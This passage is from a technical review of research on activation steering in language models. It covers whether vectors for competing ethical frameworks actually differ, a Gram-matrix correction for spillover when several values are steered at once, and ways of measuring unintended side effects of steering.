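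Scoring the content of the reasoning would be an improvement. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with expert criteria for 1,000 scenarios and has another 150 examples for reasoning under five ethical theories. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when models and human philosophers listed the relevant considerations in a dilemma, the best models covered 89% of the philosophers' points. If an unsteered model can mention both the duties and the consequences, finding duties in a steered answer is weak evidence of what decided the verdict. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) adds to this doubt, because it reports that the vectors for duty-based and consequence-based reasoning can be substituted for each other.

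A more direct test would change the facts of a dilemma and check whether the model's verdict changes. Suppose someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house and instead works a shift to pay for a sibling's medicine. If the friend had released them from the promise beforehand, the deontologist's main objection would disappear, though the benefits would be the same. If they could have known that the medicine would not work, the utilitarian's reason for favoring the shift would disappear, though the promise would be just as binding. A model that reasons from duty should change its verdict much more in the first case than in the second, and a model that reasons from consequences should do the reverse.

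## A stricter control: does a framework's vector deliver that framework?

A vector built from an instruction to reason as a Kantian might make a model's answers more Kantian, or it might make the model bring in ethical theory of any kind. In the second case, the answers would also become more utilitarian, and a study that scored only Kantian reasoning would miss it. Weilun Xu, who also led the probing study of five frameworks, and Zipeng Sun tested which of these happens in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026). In three small models, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed the answers in much the same way, while prompting separated the two frameworks clearly.

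### What the usual baselines leave open

Steering studies usually compare steered answers with unsteered ones, which shows that the vector changed something. Many also compare against a random vector of the same length, to show that the change is more than any disturbance of that size would cause. Neither comparison identifies which part of the vector caused the change.

Researchers build a framework's vector by taking the model's activations under an instruction such as "apply Kantian deontology" and subtracting its activations under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. The instructions differ both in whether they ask for an ethical framework and in which one they ask for, so the vector contains both differences. Steering with it is therefore what philosophers of causation call a "fat-handed" intervention, one that changes a second relevant variable along with the intended one.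 Subtracting the effect of a random vector doesn't separate the two differences, because a random vector contains neither.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that a model's outputs can't identify a unique vector for a concept. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation with a small strength $\alpha$ changes the output scores by roughly $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each entry of the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. In their experiments on traits such as formality and sentiment, the difference of means and the first principal component had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the trait scores differed little. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that hardly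 steer at all would also have similar effects. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ with no effect on one question may have an effect on the next. But they are right that a change in behaviour doesn't by itself justify naming a vector after a concept.

There is also direct evidence that one vector can combine several things. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations from unsafe and safe answers. The "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

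Few steering studies look for effects of this kind. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three checks: whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves properties closely related to the target, and whether it still preserves those properties when the type of input changes. Of the twelve methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included the first check. Only one fully included the second, another partly included it, and none included the third.

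### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun use the competing framework's vector as the control. They build a Kantian vector $v_K$ and a utilitarian vector $v_U$ from the same situations with the same method, and score every answer for both frameworks. Anything the two vectors share should then affect a given score about equally, so it cancels when the vectors' effects on that score are compared.

Let $Y_F(q)$ be the score for framework $F$ when the researcher applies $q$, which may be an instruction or a vector, and let $Y_F(0)$ be the score without it. Write $t$ for the target framework and $\bar t$ for its competitor. The *selectivity* of $q$ is how much more it moves the target's score than the competitor's:

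$$\mathrm{Sel}(q) = \big[Y_t(q)-Y_t(0)\big]-\big[Y_{\bar t}(q)-Y_{\bar t}(0)\big].$$

The *specificity* of a vector compares it with its rival on a single score:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t}).$$

The test result is the average of $\mathrm{Spec}(K)$ and $\mathrm{Spec}(U)$. The unsteered scores cancel in this average, so it always equals the average selectivity of the two vectors toward their own targets.

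Suppose unsteered answers score 0.70 for Kantian and 0.50 for utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian vector raises these scores to 0.80 and 0.60, and the utilitarian vector raises them to 0.78 and 0.62. Compared with the unsteered answers, the Kantian vector works, because it raises the Kantian score by 0.10. But the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.08, so $\mathrm{Spec}(K)$ is only 0.02. $\mathrm{Spec}(U)$ is 0.62 − 0.60, also 0.02. The selectivity is 0.00 for the Kantian vector and 0.04 for the utilitarian vector, so the average selectivity is 0.02, the same as the average $\mathrm{Spec}$.

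Averaging the two specificities also guards against a difference in strength between the vectors. If the Kantian vector pushed harder than the other toward ethical theory in general, it would raise $\mathrm{Spec}(K)$ and lower $\mathrm{Spec}(U)$. These errors cancel as long as the two scores respond about equally to the general push.

Xu and Sun used an equivalence test because a small or noisy experiment can fail to find a difference between two vectors even when one exists. They fixed a margin of 1/12 in advance, which is half a point on their six-point rubric. A pair of vectors counts as below the margin only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on their difference is below 1/12, with a second statistical test as confirmation. If the data are too noisy to place the pair on either side of the margin, the result is "undetermined".

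Prompting is the positive control. If the scores could not separate answers to an explicit Kantian instruction from answers to an explicit utilitarian one, we could not tell whether low specificity for the vectors came from the vectors or from the scoring.

### What happened in three models

Xu and Sun used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, with moral dilemmas from MoReBench and from MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios with two possible actions. They built the vectors from 64 situations and kept others for evaluation. They computed a mean, a first principal direction and the weights of a classifier from the paired differences between framework and neutral instructions. They added the resulting vectors at layer 20 of 32, at the last prompt token and at every generated token.

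A larger Qwen model scored the answers. For each framework, it gave up to two points for the moral standard used, two for applying that standard to the situation, and two for how well it supported the conclusion. The rubric gives no credit for merely naming a framework, which avoids the main weakness of Yuan and colleagues' measure.

Xu and Sun tested all three kinds of vector on eight held-out situations. In every model, all six combinations of vector type and positive strength fell below the margin. They then repeated the test on 24 more situations with the mean-difference vectors at the higher strength. These are the results for all 32 situations:

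| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of prompting with the framework's name | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average specificity of the vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound on that specificity (margin: 0.083) | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pairs of vectors that gave identical answers | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The last row does not depend on any judge. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each vector produces one fixed answer per prompt. If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same answer word for word, that pair has a specificity of zero under any fixed scoring rule.

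In one published example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy, citing honesty, due process and the harm to a student who might be innocent. The judge gave this answer 0.83 for both frameworks. With a Kantian instruction, the scores became 1.00 and 0.00. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83.

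In this example, the instruction raised the Kantian score by only 0.17, and the rest of its high selectivity came from removing utilitarian reasons. Ordinary answers often mix Kantian and utilitarian reasons, so a vector that only added Kantian ones would have had little room to improve the score here. A user who wants a purely Kantian answer also needs the other reasons removed, which an instruction does well.

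The main weakness of this experiment is that the steering was gentle, and two vectors that have little effect will easily pass a test of equivalence. The highest strength was between a sixth and a half of the "natural norm", the length of the average difference between activations under the framework's instructions and under neutral ones. On the held-out situations, no vector had a large enough effect to count as useful by the study's own rule. In Qwen, most of the identical pairs also matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed it.

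The runs at higher strength are therefore more informative, though their results are less clear. At the natural norm, the average specificity of the mean-difference vectors was 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in both OLMo and Qwen, but only Llama's result was precise enough to count as below the margin. At twice that strength, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. OLMo's value exceeds the margin, though its text had deteriorated beyond the study's quality limits, and the results for Llama and Qwen are undetermined. Vectors built from instructions that only named the framework also exceeded the margin in OLMo, at 0.12, without that loss of quality. But the utilitarian vectors in these OLMo pairs *lowered* the utilitarian score, and the specificity was positive only because the Kantian vectors lowered it further.

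It is thus fair to call the vectors interchangeable at low strength. At higher strength, the data show only that these pairs reached at most about a sixth of prompting's selectivity. The practical result for steerable pluralism is similar at either strength. A developer who offered users one such vector per ethical theory would be offering roughly the same change under several names.

The scores are also uncertain because no humans rated the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored part of the data and put every prompting condition and every mean-difference vector it scored in the same class as the Qwen judge had. But the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34, and their utilitarian scores at 0.43 to 0.68. The judges also disagreed about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen. Under both judges, however, the two vectors had effects similar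 to each other.

### How much of the vector distinguishes the frameworks

The geometry of the vectors helps explain the result. Any two vectors can be split into what they share and what separates them:

$$v_K = s + d,\qquad v_U = s - d,$$

with $s = (v_K+v_U)/2$ and $d = (v_K-v_U)/2$. If both have length $r$ and the cosine between them is $c$, then

$$\lVert v_K - v_U\rVert^2 = 2r^2(1-c),$$

and since $d$ is half of that difference,

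$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{r} = \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

The measured cosines were about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. An intermediate value of $c = 0.875$ gives $\rho = \sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25$. Then $\rho^2$ is about 6%, so about 94% of each vector's squared length is common to both frameworks. The model's activations under the Kantian and utilitarian instructions are therefore only half as far from each other as either is from the activations under the neutral instruction.

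The same number predicts how well the vectors can separate the frameworks. For small pushes, suppose that an edit of strength $\alpha$ along $u$ moves answers toward the Kantian side by $\alpha\, g\cdot u$, for some fixed vector $g$. With $v_K$ and $v_U$ scaled to length 1, the average specificity is

$$\frac{\alpha\, g\cdot v_K - \alpha\, g\cdot v_U}{2} = \alpha\, g\cdot d = \alpha\rho\; g\cdot \hat d,$$

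where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. The shared part cancels, whatever it does to the answers. With $\rho = 0.25$, an edit of the same size along $\hat d$ alone should separate the frameworks four times as well.

Part of the overlap is built in, because both vectors start from the same neutral point. As with the social-norm control that Yu and colleagues used for the moral foundations, the cosine would already be 0.5 if the neutral group and the two framework groups were equally far apart. A value near 0.9 is well above that, and far above the mean cosine of about 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found between probe directions for the moral foundations. A cosine of 0.26 would leave 37% of the squared length to distinguish one foundation from another. Those directions came from sentences about different moral topics, each with its own neutral match, not from instructions. The overlap between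 two moral vectors depends heavily on what a researcher contrasts to build them.

### Why the shared part looks like a request

$s$ could represent ethical justification in general, the mere presence of a longer instruction, or the request to apply some framework. Xu and Sun compared it with two other shifts in the model's activations, one from an instruction to apply an ethical framework without saying which, and the other from adding a non-moral paragraph as long as the framework definitions. In every model, $s$ was closer to the shift from the unnamed framework than to the shift from the filler paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories of morality shared the same large component.

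Steering gave similar results. Vectors from instructions that named a framework without defining it acted much like vectors from full definitions. The filler vector left both scores unchanged, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

The request does not seem to be specifically ethical either. Xu and Sun also recorded activations under instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective. The component those two shared overlapped considerably with the shared ethical component (cosine of about 0.7). Much of a "Kantian vector" might therefore represent the instruction to answer from a stated theoretical perspective.

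Adding the shared component alone still moved answers toward the Kantian side, by a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth, because disturbing the model tended to lower the utilitarian score. The shared component's effect was clearly stronger than this only in OLMo. Because both frameworks' vectors contain the shared component, a utilitarian vector can make an answer less utilitarian, and a Kantian vector can look more precise than it is.

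### What a pair of tones adds

To check whether any vector built this way could pass the test, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone the same way, at the same layer. The two vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, and each moved answers toward its own tone. At twice the natural norm, their average specificity was 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, well above the margin of 0.083. All three pairs also passed under the second judge.

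This counts against the idea that the method, the layer or the test caused the framework vectors to fail. It also fits the geometric explanation, since the tone vectors overlap less and separate better. But tones and ethical theories differ in more than the cosine similarity of their vectors. Cheerful or gloomy wording can appear in almost any sentence, while a Kantian argument has to identify a principle and apply it to the case. Steering with the economic and legal vectors would be a better comparison, because those perspectives also require an argument and their vectors share a large component. If they failed in the same way as the ethical vectors, overlap would be a more convincing explanation.

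### Steering along the difference alone

If the shared component is the problem, one remedy is to remove it and steer along $d$. At its natural norm, this edit recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector with the same norm as the framework vectors. At higher strengths, it recovered a quarter to four tenths before the text became too incoherent or inaccurate, while a random vector of comparable norm recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural norm, Llama and Qwen reached just under half, but their text was unacceptable, and OLMo kept generating until it reached the length limit.

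That is a real improvement over the original vectors, though the scores again depend on the judge. Claude scored the edits in one of the axis's two directions at or below zero. I would not rely on the 0.4 figure in a product without human ratings.

A vector might also fall short because it averages over many situations. Xu and Sun tested this by giving each situation its own vector, the difference between the model's activations on that dilemma under two instructions. These vectors did no better than the averaged ones. Steering at other layers did not solve the problem either. Of the 24 layer and strength settings they tried, only one reached the margin (0.09, at layer 26 in Llama), and the result did not hold at neighbouring layers.

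Another experiment suggests what the vectors lack. Xu and Sun replaced the activations of the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from the same prompt under a framework instruction. This necessarily made the model's next-word probabilities identical to those of the instructed model. But the answers that followed recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often produced the same answer. This is probably because an instruction stays in the text, so each new token can draw on the activations of the instruction's tokens through attention. Editing only the last position does not supply those activations.

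More elaborate edits might deliver the requested framework. Prefix tuning, for example, trains a set of activations that the model can attend to as if they belonged to earlier tokens. Xu and Sun did not test trained or nonlinear edits, so their result applies only to adding vectors and replacing the state of one token. For now, prompting is the more reliable way to get a requested framework, as it was for the broad range of concepts in the AxBench benchmark.

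### Why two other studies found control

Yuan and colleagues reported close control over the balance between the two theories, and Shi reported large effects from a direction that separates rule-framed from consequence-framed questions. Neither result directly contradicts Xu and Sun, because both studies looked for directions that separate one side from the other and did not steer with the difference between a framework and a neutral instruction. A simple subtraction, $v_K - v_U = 2d$, removes the shared request. The two studies used more complicated methods with the same aim, so their results should be compared with steering along $d$, which worked in part.

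The studies also measured different things. Yuan and colleagues measured which theory the model names, and Shi measured approval. Either can change while the model's reasons stay the same. If a vector strengthened both kinds of reasoning equally, the model's choice between two names would not reveal it, but scoring every answer for both frameworks can.

The human ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected seem harder to reconcile with Xu and Sun, since most justifications did match the theory they named. But the model wrote the name first, and words like "From a utilitarian perspective" can act as a prompt for the rest of the sentence. Prompting separates the frameworks very well, so steering may only have influenced which theory the model named, and the model could then have followed that cue to a suitable reason as it ordinarily would. A test would be to write the name into an unsteered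 answer and have people rate the justification that follows. If those ratings were just as high, the original ratings would not be evidence that steering had shaped the reasons.

The type of edit may matter too. Yuan and colleagues changed activations at many layers and reset them to a chosen value at every token, while Xu and Sun mostly added a fixed vector at one layer. When Xu and Sun added framework vectors at three layers at once, the effect was similar to adding a larger vector at one layer. They did not try resetting activations or blocking selected units, so Yuan and colleagues' method could still control the model's reasons better. Scoring answers from that method with Xu and Sun's rubric, without asking the model to name a theory, would settle much of the disagreement.

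In Shi's experiment, adding the direction made the model more permissive however the question was framed. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* offers a possible explanation. In its models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, steering changed endorsement about as much as it changed the emphasis on a framework. If so, moral vectors have endorsement in common. This account and the one in which the vectors share a request to apply a theory could both be right, because Xu and Sun varied the instruction while holding the situation fixed, so there is little reason to expect endorsement to dominate their vectors.

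The workshop paper also gives some reason to expect substitution between frameworks in models larger than the three Xu and Sun tested, though nobody has run the competing-target test on those models. Xu and Sun also didn't score verdicts. Under their rubric, a Kantian argument against lying would get full marks whether or not the model would still lie to save a life. That is the kind of case where a user would most need the two frameworks to give different verdicts.

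## Steering several values at once: the geometry of spillover

Steering vectors for different values usually overlap, as the Kantian and utilitarian ones did for Xu and Sun, so adding a vector for one value also pushes the model toward the other. Suppose someone asks a model about nuclear power and wants 70% of the emphasis on social justice and 30% on future generations. The obvious method is to add the two values' vectors with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but when they overlap, this produces a different mixture from the one requested. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, worked out the size of this error and proposed a correction that takes almost no computation.

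### How overlap becomes spillover

Let $d_1,\dots,d_K$ be the steering vectors for $K$ values, each scaled to length 1, and let $D$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The request is a list of weights $w$, here (0.7, 0.3). Ordinary steering adds $Dw$ to the activation. Its projection onto $d_j$ says how far it pushes toward value $j$:

$$d_j^\top D w = (Gw)_j = \sum_k G_{jk}\,w_k, \qquad G = D^\top D.$$

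The entry $G_{jk}$ of the Gram matrix $G$ is the cosine between the vectors for values $j$ and $k$. Each value therefore receives its own weight plus every other weight multiplied by the corresponding cosine.

If the vectors for two values have a cosine of 0.7, a request for value one alone, $w = (1, 0)$, gives projections of 1 and 0.7. Value two gets 70% as much push as value one, even though the user didn't ask for it. The 70/30 request, $w = (0.7, 0.3)$, gives 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, which is a split of about 54 to 46. Stronger steering does not help, because it multiplies both projections by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

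The correction looks for coefficients $\alpha$ whose projections equal the requested weights. These satisfy $G\alpha = w$, so $\alpha = G^{-1}w$. In the example,

$$G^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.7\\ -0.7 & 1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.96 & -1.37\\ -1.37 & 1.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

To steer toward value one alone, the method adds 1.96 of the first vector and subtracts 1.37 of the second. The projections onto the two vectors are then 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{w^\top G^{-1}w} = \sqrt{1.96} = 1.4$, 40% longer than the uncorrected one. For the 70/30 request, the coefficients are 0.96 and −0.37. The second is negative because adding 0.96 of the first vector already gives a projection of 0.67 onto the second, more than the 0.3 requested.

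Pan and colleagues summarise the overlap by the condition number of $G$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With two values and a cosine of $c$, the eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, so a cosine of 0.7 gives 1.7/0.3, or about 5.7. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to requests for both values equally, where the vectors reinforce each other. Requests for one value at the expense of the other correspond to the smaller eigenvalue and need coefficients 5.7 times as large as equal requests do. At a cosine of 0.95 the condition number is 39, and the correction has to subtract large, nearly equal quantities, which magnifies any error in the vectors.

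*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the basic idea. Across four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding several vectors worked when they were roughly at right angles and became less reliable as their cosine similarity rose.

### Four values in answers about climate

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues took 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange. They merged twelve candidate values into four: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics, which covers later generations, ecology and precaution. They computed the vector for each value by averaging the difference between a model's activations when it answered as a persona who prizes that value and its activations when it answered neutrally.

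In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, and the condition number was 24.4. About three quarters of the variation lay along one component that all four vectors shared almost equally. Pan and colleagues interpret this component as a general instruction to be opinionated, much like the shared request to apply a framework in Xu and Sun's vectors.

They steered toward one value at a time on 200 questions. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose the answer that put more emphasis on a given value, with ties counting as half. The *target effect* is the share of comparisons that the steered answer wins on the requested value. *Spillover* is the steered answer's average share on the other three values. The *net steering effect* is the target effect minus spillover. A share of 50% means steering made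 no difference.

| Vectors | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Mean difference, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Principal component, uncorrected | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

For the mean-difference vectors, 6.5 of the 8.1 points gained come from lower spillover. The target effect rose by 1.6 points and remained small.

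The uncorrected result does not fit the geometry well. The average cosine between the vectors was about 0.69, so if text followed the projections, a target effect 5.2 points above chance should have come with spillover about 3.6 points above chance. Spillover was in fact slightly below 50%. The correction lowered it to 42.9%, which means that the corrected answers emphasised the other three values less than an ordinary answer does. A weight of zero is supposed to leave a value alone, and by that standard the corrected principal-component vectors did better, since they had the highest target effect and left the other values where they were. Their net steering effect is only about half as large, however, because that measure keeps rising as the other values are suppressed. For future ethics, the corrected mean-difference vector had a target effect of 48.8%, so it did not increase emphasis on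 future ethics, yet its net effect was 2.7 points.

The corrected vectors may also have steered the model more strongly. Pan and colleagues describe replacing $w$ with $G^{-1}w$ as the only change at generation time, and their Gram matrix implies that the four corrected vectors are 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones. If they did not rescale the result, the comparison does not separate the effect of a better direction from the effect of stronger steering.

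In a smaller test on 20 questions, raising the strength of uncorrected steering from 15 to 45 left spillover at 63% to 65% but increased the target effect from 62.5% to 74.4%, so the net effect rose from −0.6 to 11.7. Greater strength therefore helped somewhat in the generated text, although it cannot help in the geometry. Uncorrected steering at strength 45 did about as well as corrected steering at 26, the strength used in the main experiment (11.7 against 10.4). At lower strengths, the correction kept an advantage even after accounting for vector length. Twenty questions are too few to separate the two explanations, but it would be easy to compare vectors of equal length on all 200.

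### Other subjects, models and judges

The correction improved the net steering effect of the mean-difference vectors in every setting that Pan and colleagues tried with one value at a time:

| Setting | Condition number | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.4 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Climate, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Climate, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
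| Medical ethics | 5.3 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
| Climate, 8 values | 157.6 | −3.5 | 9.0 |
| Climate, 10 values | 208.7 | −3.4 | 6.7 |
| Climate, 12 values | 329.7 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

That consistency is the best argument for the method, but the condition number poorly predicts how much the method helps. Medical ethics has the least overlap and one of the largest gains. About three quarters of that gain comes from a single value, reliance on evidence, while steering toward duties of care got slightly worse. In Qwen, the whole improvement came from the target effect, which rose from 59.6% to 65.0%, while spillover also rose slightly, from 57.1% to 57.8%. The geometry does not explain why a method designed to remove spillover sometimes strengthens the target effect instead.

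Most of these results depend on language models as judges. GPT-4o rescored 50 of the climate questions and gave the corrected vectors 15.4 points, almost the same as DeepSeek's 15.3. On individual comparisons the two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Human annotators also rated 240 comparisons between steered and unsteered answers. On the requested value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction (about 16 of 49 comparisons) and 15% without it (about 7 of 47). On the other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without. The annotators therefore saw a gain on the requested value, whereas automated judging mainly showed less spillover. These percentages count ties as failures and leave out how often annotators preferred the unsteered answer, so they neither confirm nor rule out suppression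 of the other values.

None of these tests covers the request for 70% of one value and 30% of another. Pan and colleagues tried mixed requests only with equal weights, arguing that the correction must carry over because it is linear. It does carry over for the projections, but the evidence in the text is weaker. There, the average net effect over five mixtures was 1.9 points with the correction and −2.6 without it, a difference that could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.19). Naming the wanted values in the prompt gave 6.2 points.

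The correction did worst when the two requested values overlapped most. For social justice and future ethics, which had a cosine of 0.87, steering reached 15.5 points without the correction and 3.5 with it. Part of the reason is that, for two equally weighted values with cosine $c$, $G^{-1}w = w/(1+c)$, so the correction shortens the steering vector without changing its direction. This removes the boost each value gets from steering toward the other, which helps a user who wants both.

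### The gap between detecting and steering

Pan and colleagues found directions for different values that hardly overlap, but their results suggest that these directions can't be used for steering. The directions are the weights of linear probes trained to detect which values a question involves. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the cosines between probes for different values stayed between −0.12 and 0.21, and the condition number was 1.9. But the probe for a value was nearly orthogonal to the steering vector for the same value, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Pan and colleagues conclude that probe directions detect values without affecting them, and call them "causally inert".

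Their results do not support so strong a claim. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering with the uncorrected probe directions gave a net effect of 5.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the uncorrected mean differences, and the probe directions had a slightly higher target effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both kinds of uncorrected vector had almost no effect. Two nearly perpendicular directions can evidently produce similar small changes in emphasis.

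Some gap is still to be expected, because probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object and were derived from different data. The probes were trained to detect whether a *question* involves social justice, while the steering vectors capture what changes when the model *answers* as an advocate of social justice. A model could represent the topic of a question separately from the stance of its reply.

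The probes are also less accurate than they look. Their average F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.77. The probe for the value "accuracy" scored highest, at 0.93, but 91% of the questions carried that label, so a classifier that always predicted it would have scored 0.955.

### Does separating the vectors separate the text?

The correction makes the projections exact at the layer where a researcher adds the vector, but it doesn't control what later layers do with the result. Pan and colleagues tried to estimate how the judged emphasis on each value responds to each steering coefficient, and found that the effect varied so much between questions that its standard deviation was almost twelve times its mean. Treating the response as linear was accurate only when the added vector was shorter than 1% of the activation's length, but useful steering took about 15%.

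Even at that one layer, the exactness depends on the units chosen for the activations, because different units change the cosines in the Gram matrix. A zero projection onto a steering vector does not guarantee that the corresponding value stays unchanged in the model.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, provide a direct test, though with artificial traits. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three fictitious characters, each with two traits that have no obvious connection. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training alone, the model showed neither trait. When they steered it toward the first trait, it also showed the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. The same steering did not produce the second trait in a model that had not been trained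 on the documents.

They then removed the overlap. From the vector for the first trait they subtracted its projection onto the vector for the second:

$$d_1 - (d_1\cdot d_2)\,d_2.$$

Apart from its length, this is the inverse-Gram correction for a request of (1, 0). In the earlier example, 1.96$d_1$ − 1.37$d_2$ is 1.96 times $d_1$ − 0.7$d_2$. The second trait still emerged in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, not typical ones, but they show that perpendicular vectors don't guarantee separate behaviour.

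The model had probably learned to associate a set of traits with one kind of speaker, so once an edit makes it talk like Ducky in one respect, the later layers supply the other traits. Ordinary training text could teach similar links between human values. If people who write about environmental justice also tend to write about future generations, pushing a model toward the first value may bring in the second, whatever the angle between their vectors. Hahm and colleagues also found that such links can form chains. When one set of documents linked traits A and B and another linked B and C, training the model to show A brought out C, although no document had mentioned A and C together. Developers could therefore struggle to predict which values to check.

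### Side effects outside the chosen list

The Gram correction protects only the values that a researcher includes in $D$, but steering can change much else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the results on 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl. They steered the models to reduce bias, reduce invented facts or suppress refusals, rather than toward moral values, and measured how other behaviors changed.

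Steering against invented facts shifted one model's political answers by as much as 25% to the right and another's by as much as 28% to the left. Suppressing refusals changed scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. These are extremes from many combinations of methods and models, so a typical side effect is smaller. Still, someone steering for factual reliability would have little reason to check for a political shift, and could not predict its direction from results on another model.

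Siu and colleagues measure side effects by the root-mean-square change across the datasets outside the target:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\big)^2}.$$

Because this measure squares each change, increases and decreases do not cancel out. If steering raises one unrequested value by 20 points and lowers another by 20, the measure gives 20, while the average that Pan and colleagues call spillover does not change. The squared measure would have counted the fall to 42.9% under their corrected vectors as a side effect. However, it also counts welcome changes as damage. *SteeringSafety* is also limited to a fixed set of safety behaviours, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks each cover only some of the relevant side effects.

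For values as such, the most detailed map comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward each of Schwartz's ten basic values and scored its advice on all ten. Their leakage ratio divides the unintended rise in value $j$, when they steer toward value $i$, by the rise they get from steering toward $j$ itself:

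$$\mathrm{NLR}_{j,i} = \frac{\max(\Delta_{i\to j},\,0)}{\Delta_{j\to j}}.$$

With ConVA, an earlier method that adds probe directions to the activations, the ratio averaged 0.673, so steering toward one value raised another by about two thirds as much as steering toward that other value directly would have.

The paper's own method, NeVA, edits individual neurons. It selects the few per cent of feed-forward neurons whose outputs point most strongly along or against the value's probe direction, then amplifies the contributions that support the value and weakens those that oppose it. The average ratio fell to 0.402, and most of the remaining leakage was to related values.

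Part of that improvement may come from a larger denominator. The share of answers that favoured achievement rose from 6% without steering to 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA, gains of 22 and 46 points. If steering toward another value had raised achievement by 10 points under both methods, the ratio would have dropped from 0.45 to 0.22 even though leakage was unchanged. The separate absolute changes are needed to determine how much NeVA reduced leakage.

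The scoring also makes it unclear what spilled over. Each test question asks the model to choose between an action that fits the value and one that does not, and the judge must mark any answer that weighs pros and cons as a failure. An edit that merely made the model more willing to take sides could therefore raise several values' scores at once. This would resemble the opinionated component that Pan and colleagues found in their vectors. It would also be a poor result for pluralism, since some users want a value to get more weight in a balanced answer without losing the balance.

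### Which values should move together?

Yang and colleagues describe the leakage that remains between related values as "a structural constraint rather than a fully removable artifact". Zero spillover is not always the right goal, because people who hold one value tend to hold related ones. Among the moral foundations, for example, care and fairness correlated at 0.61 in the Norwegian survey. Zero spillover may also be the wrong goal for cultural axes that are linked across countries.

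Pan and colleagues answer that a user who wants two related values to rise together can give both a positive weight, and the correction will produce exactly those projections. But users may not know which values usually go together, and this approach relies on mixed requests between overlapping values, where the correction did worst.

Survey data could supply the default instead. If steering toward care should bring about 0.6 as much fairness, the developer can ask for projections of 1 and 0.6 instead of 1 and 0. With a cosine of 0.7 between the vectors, the coefficients are then

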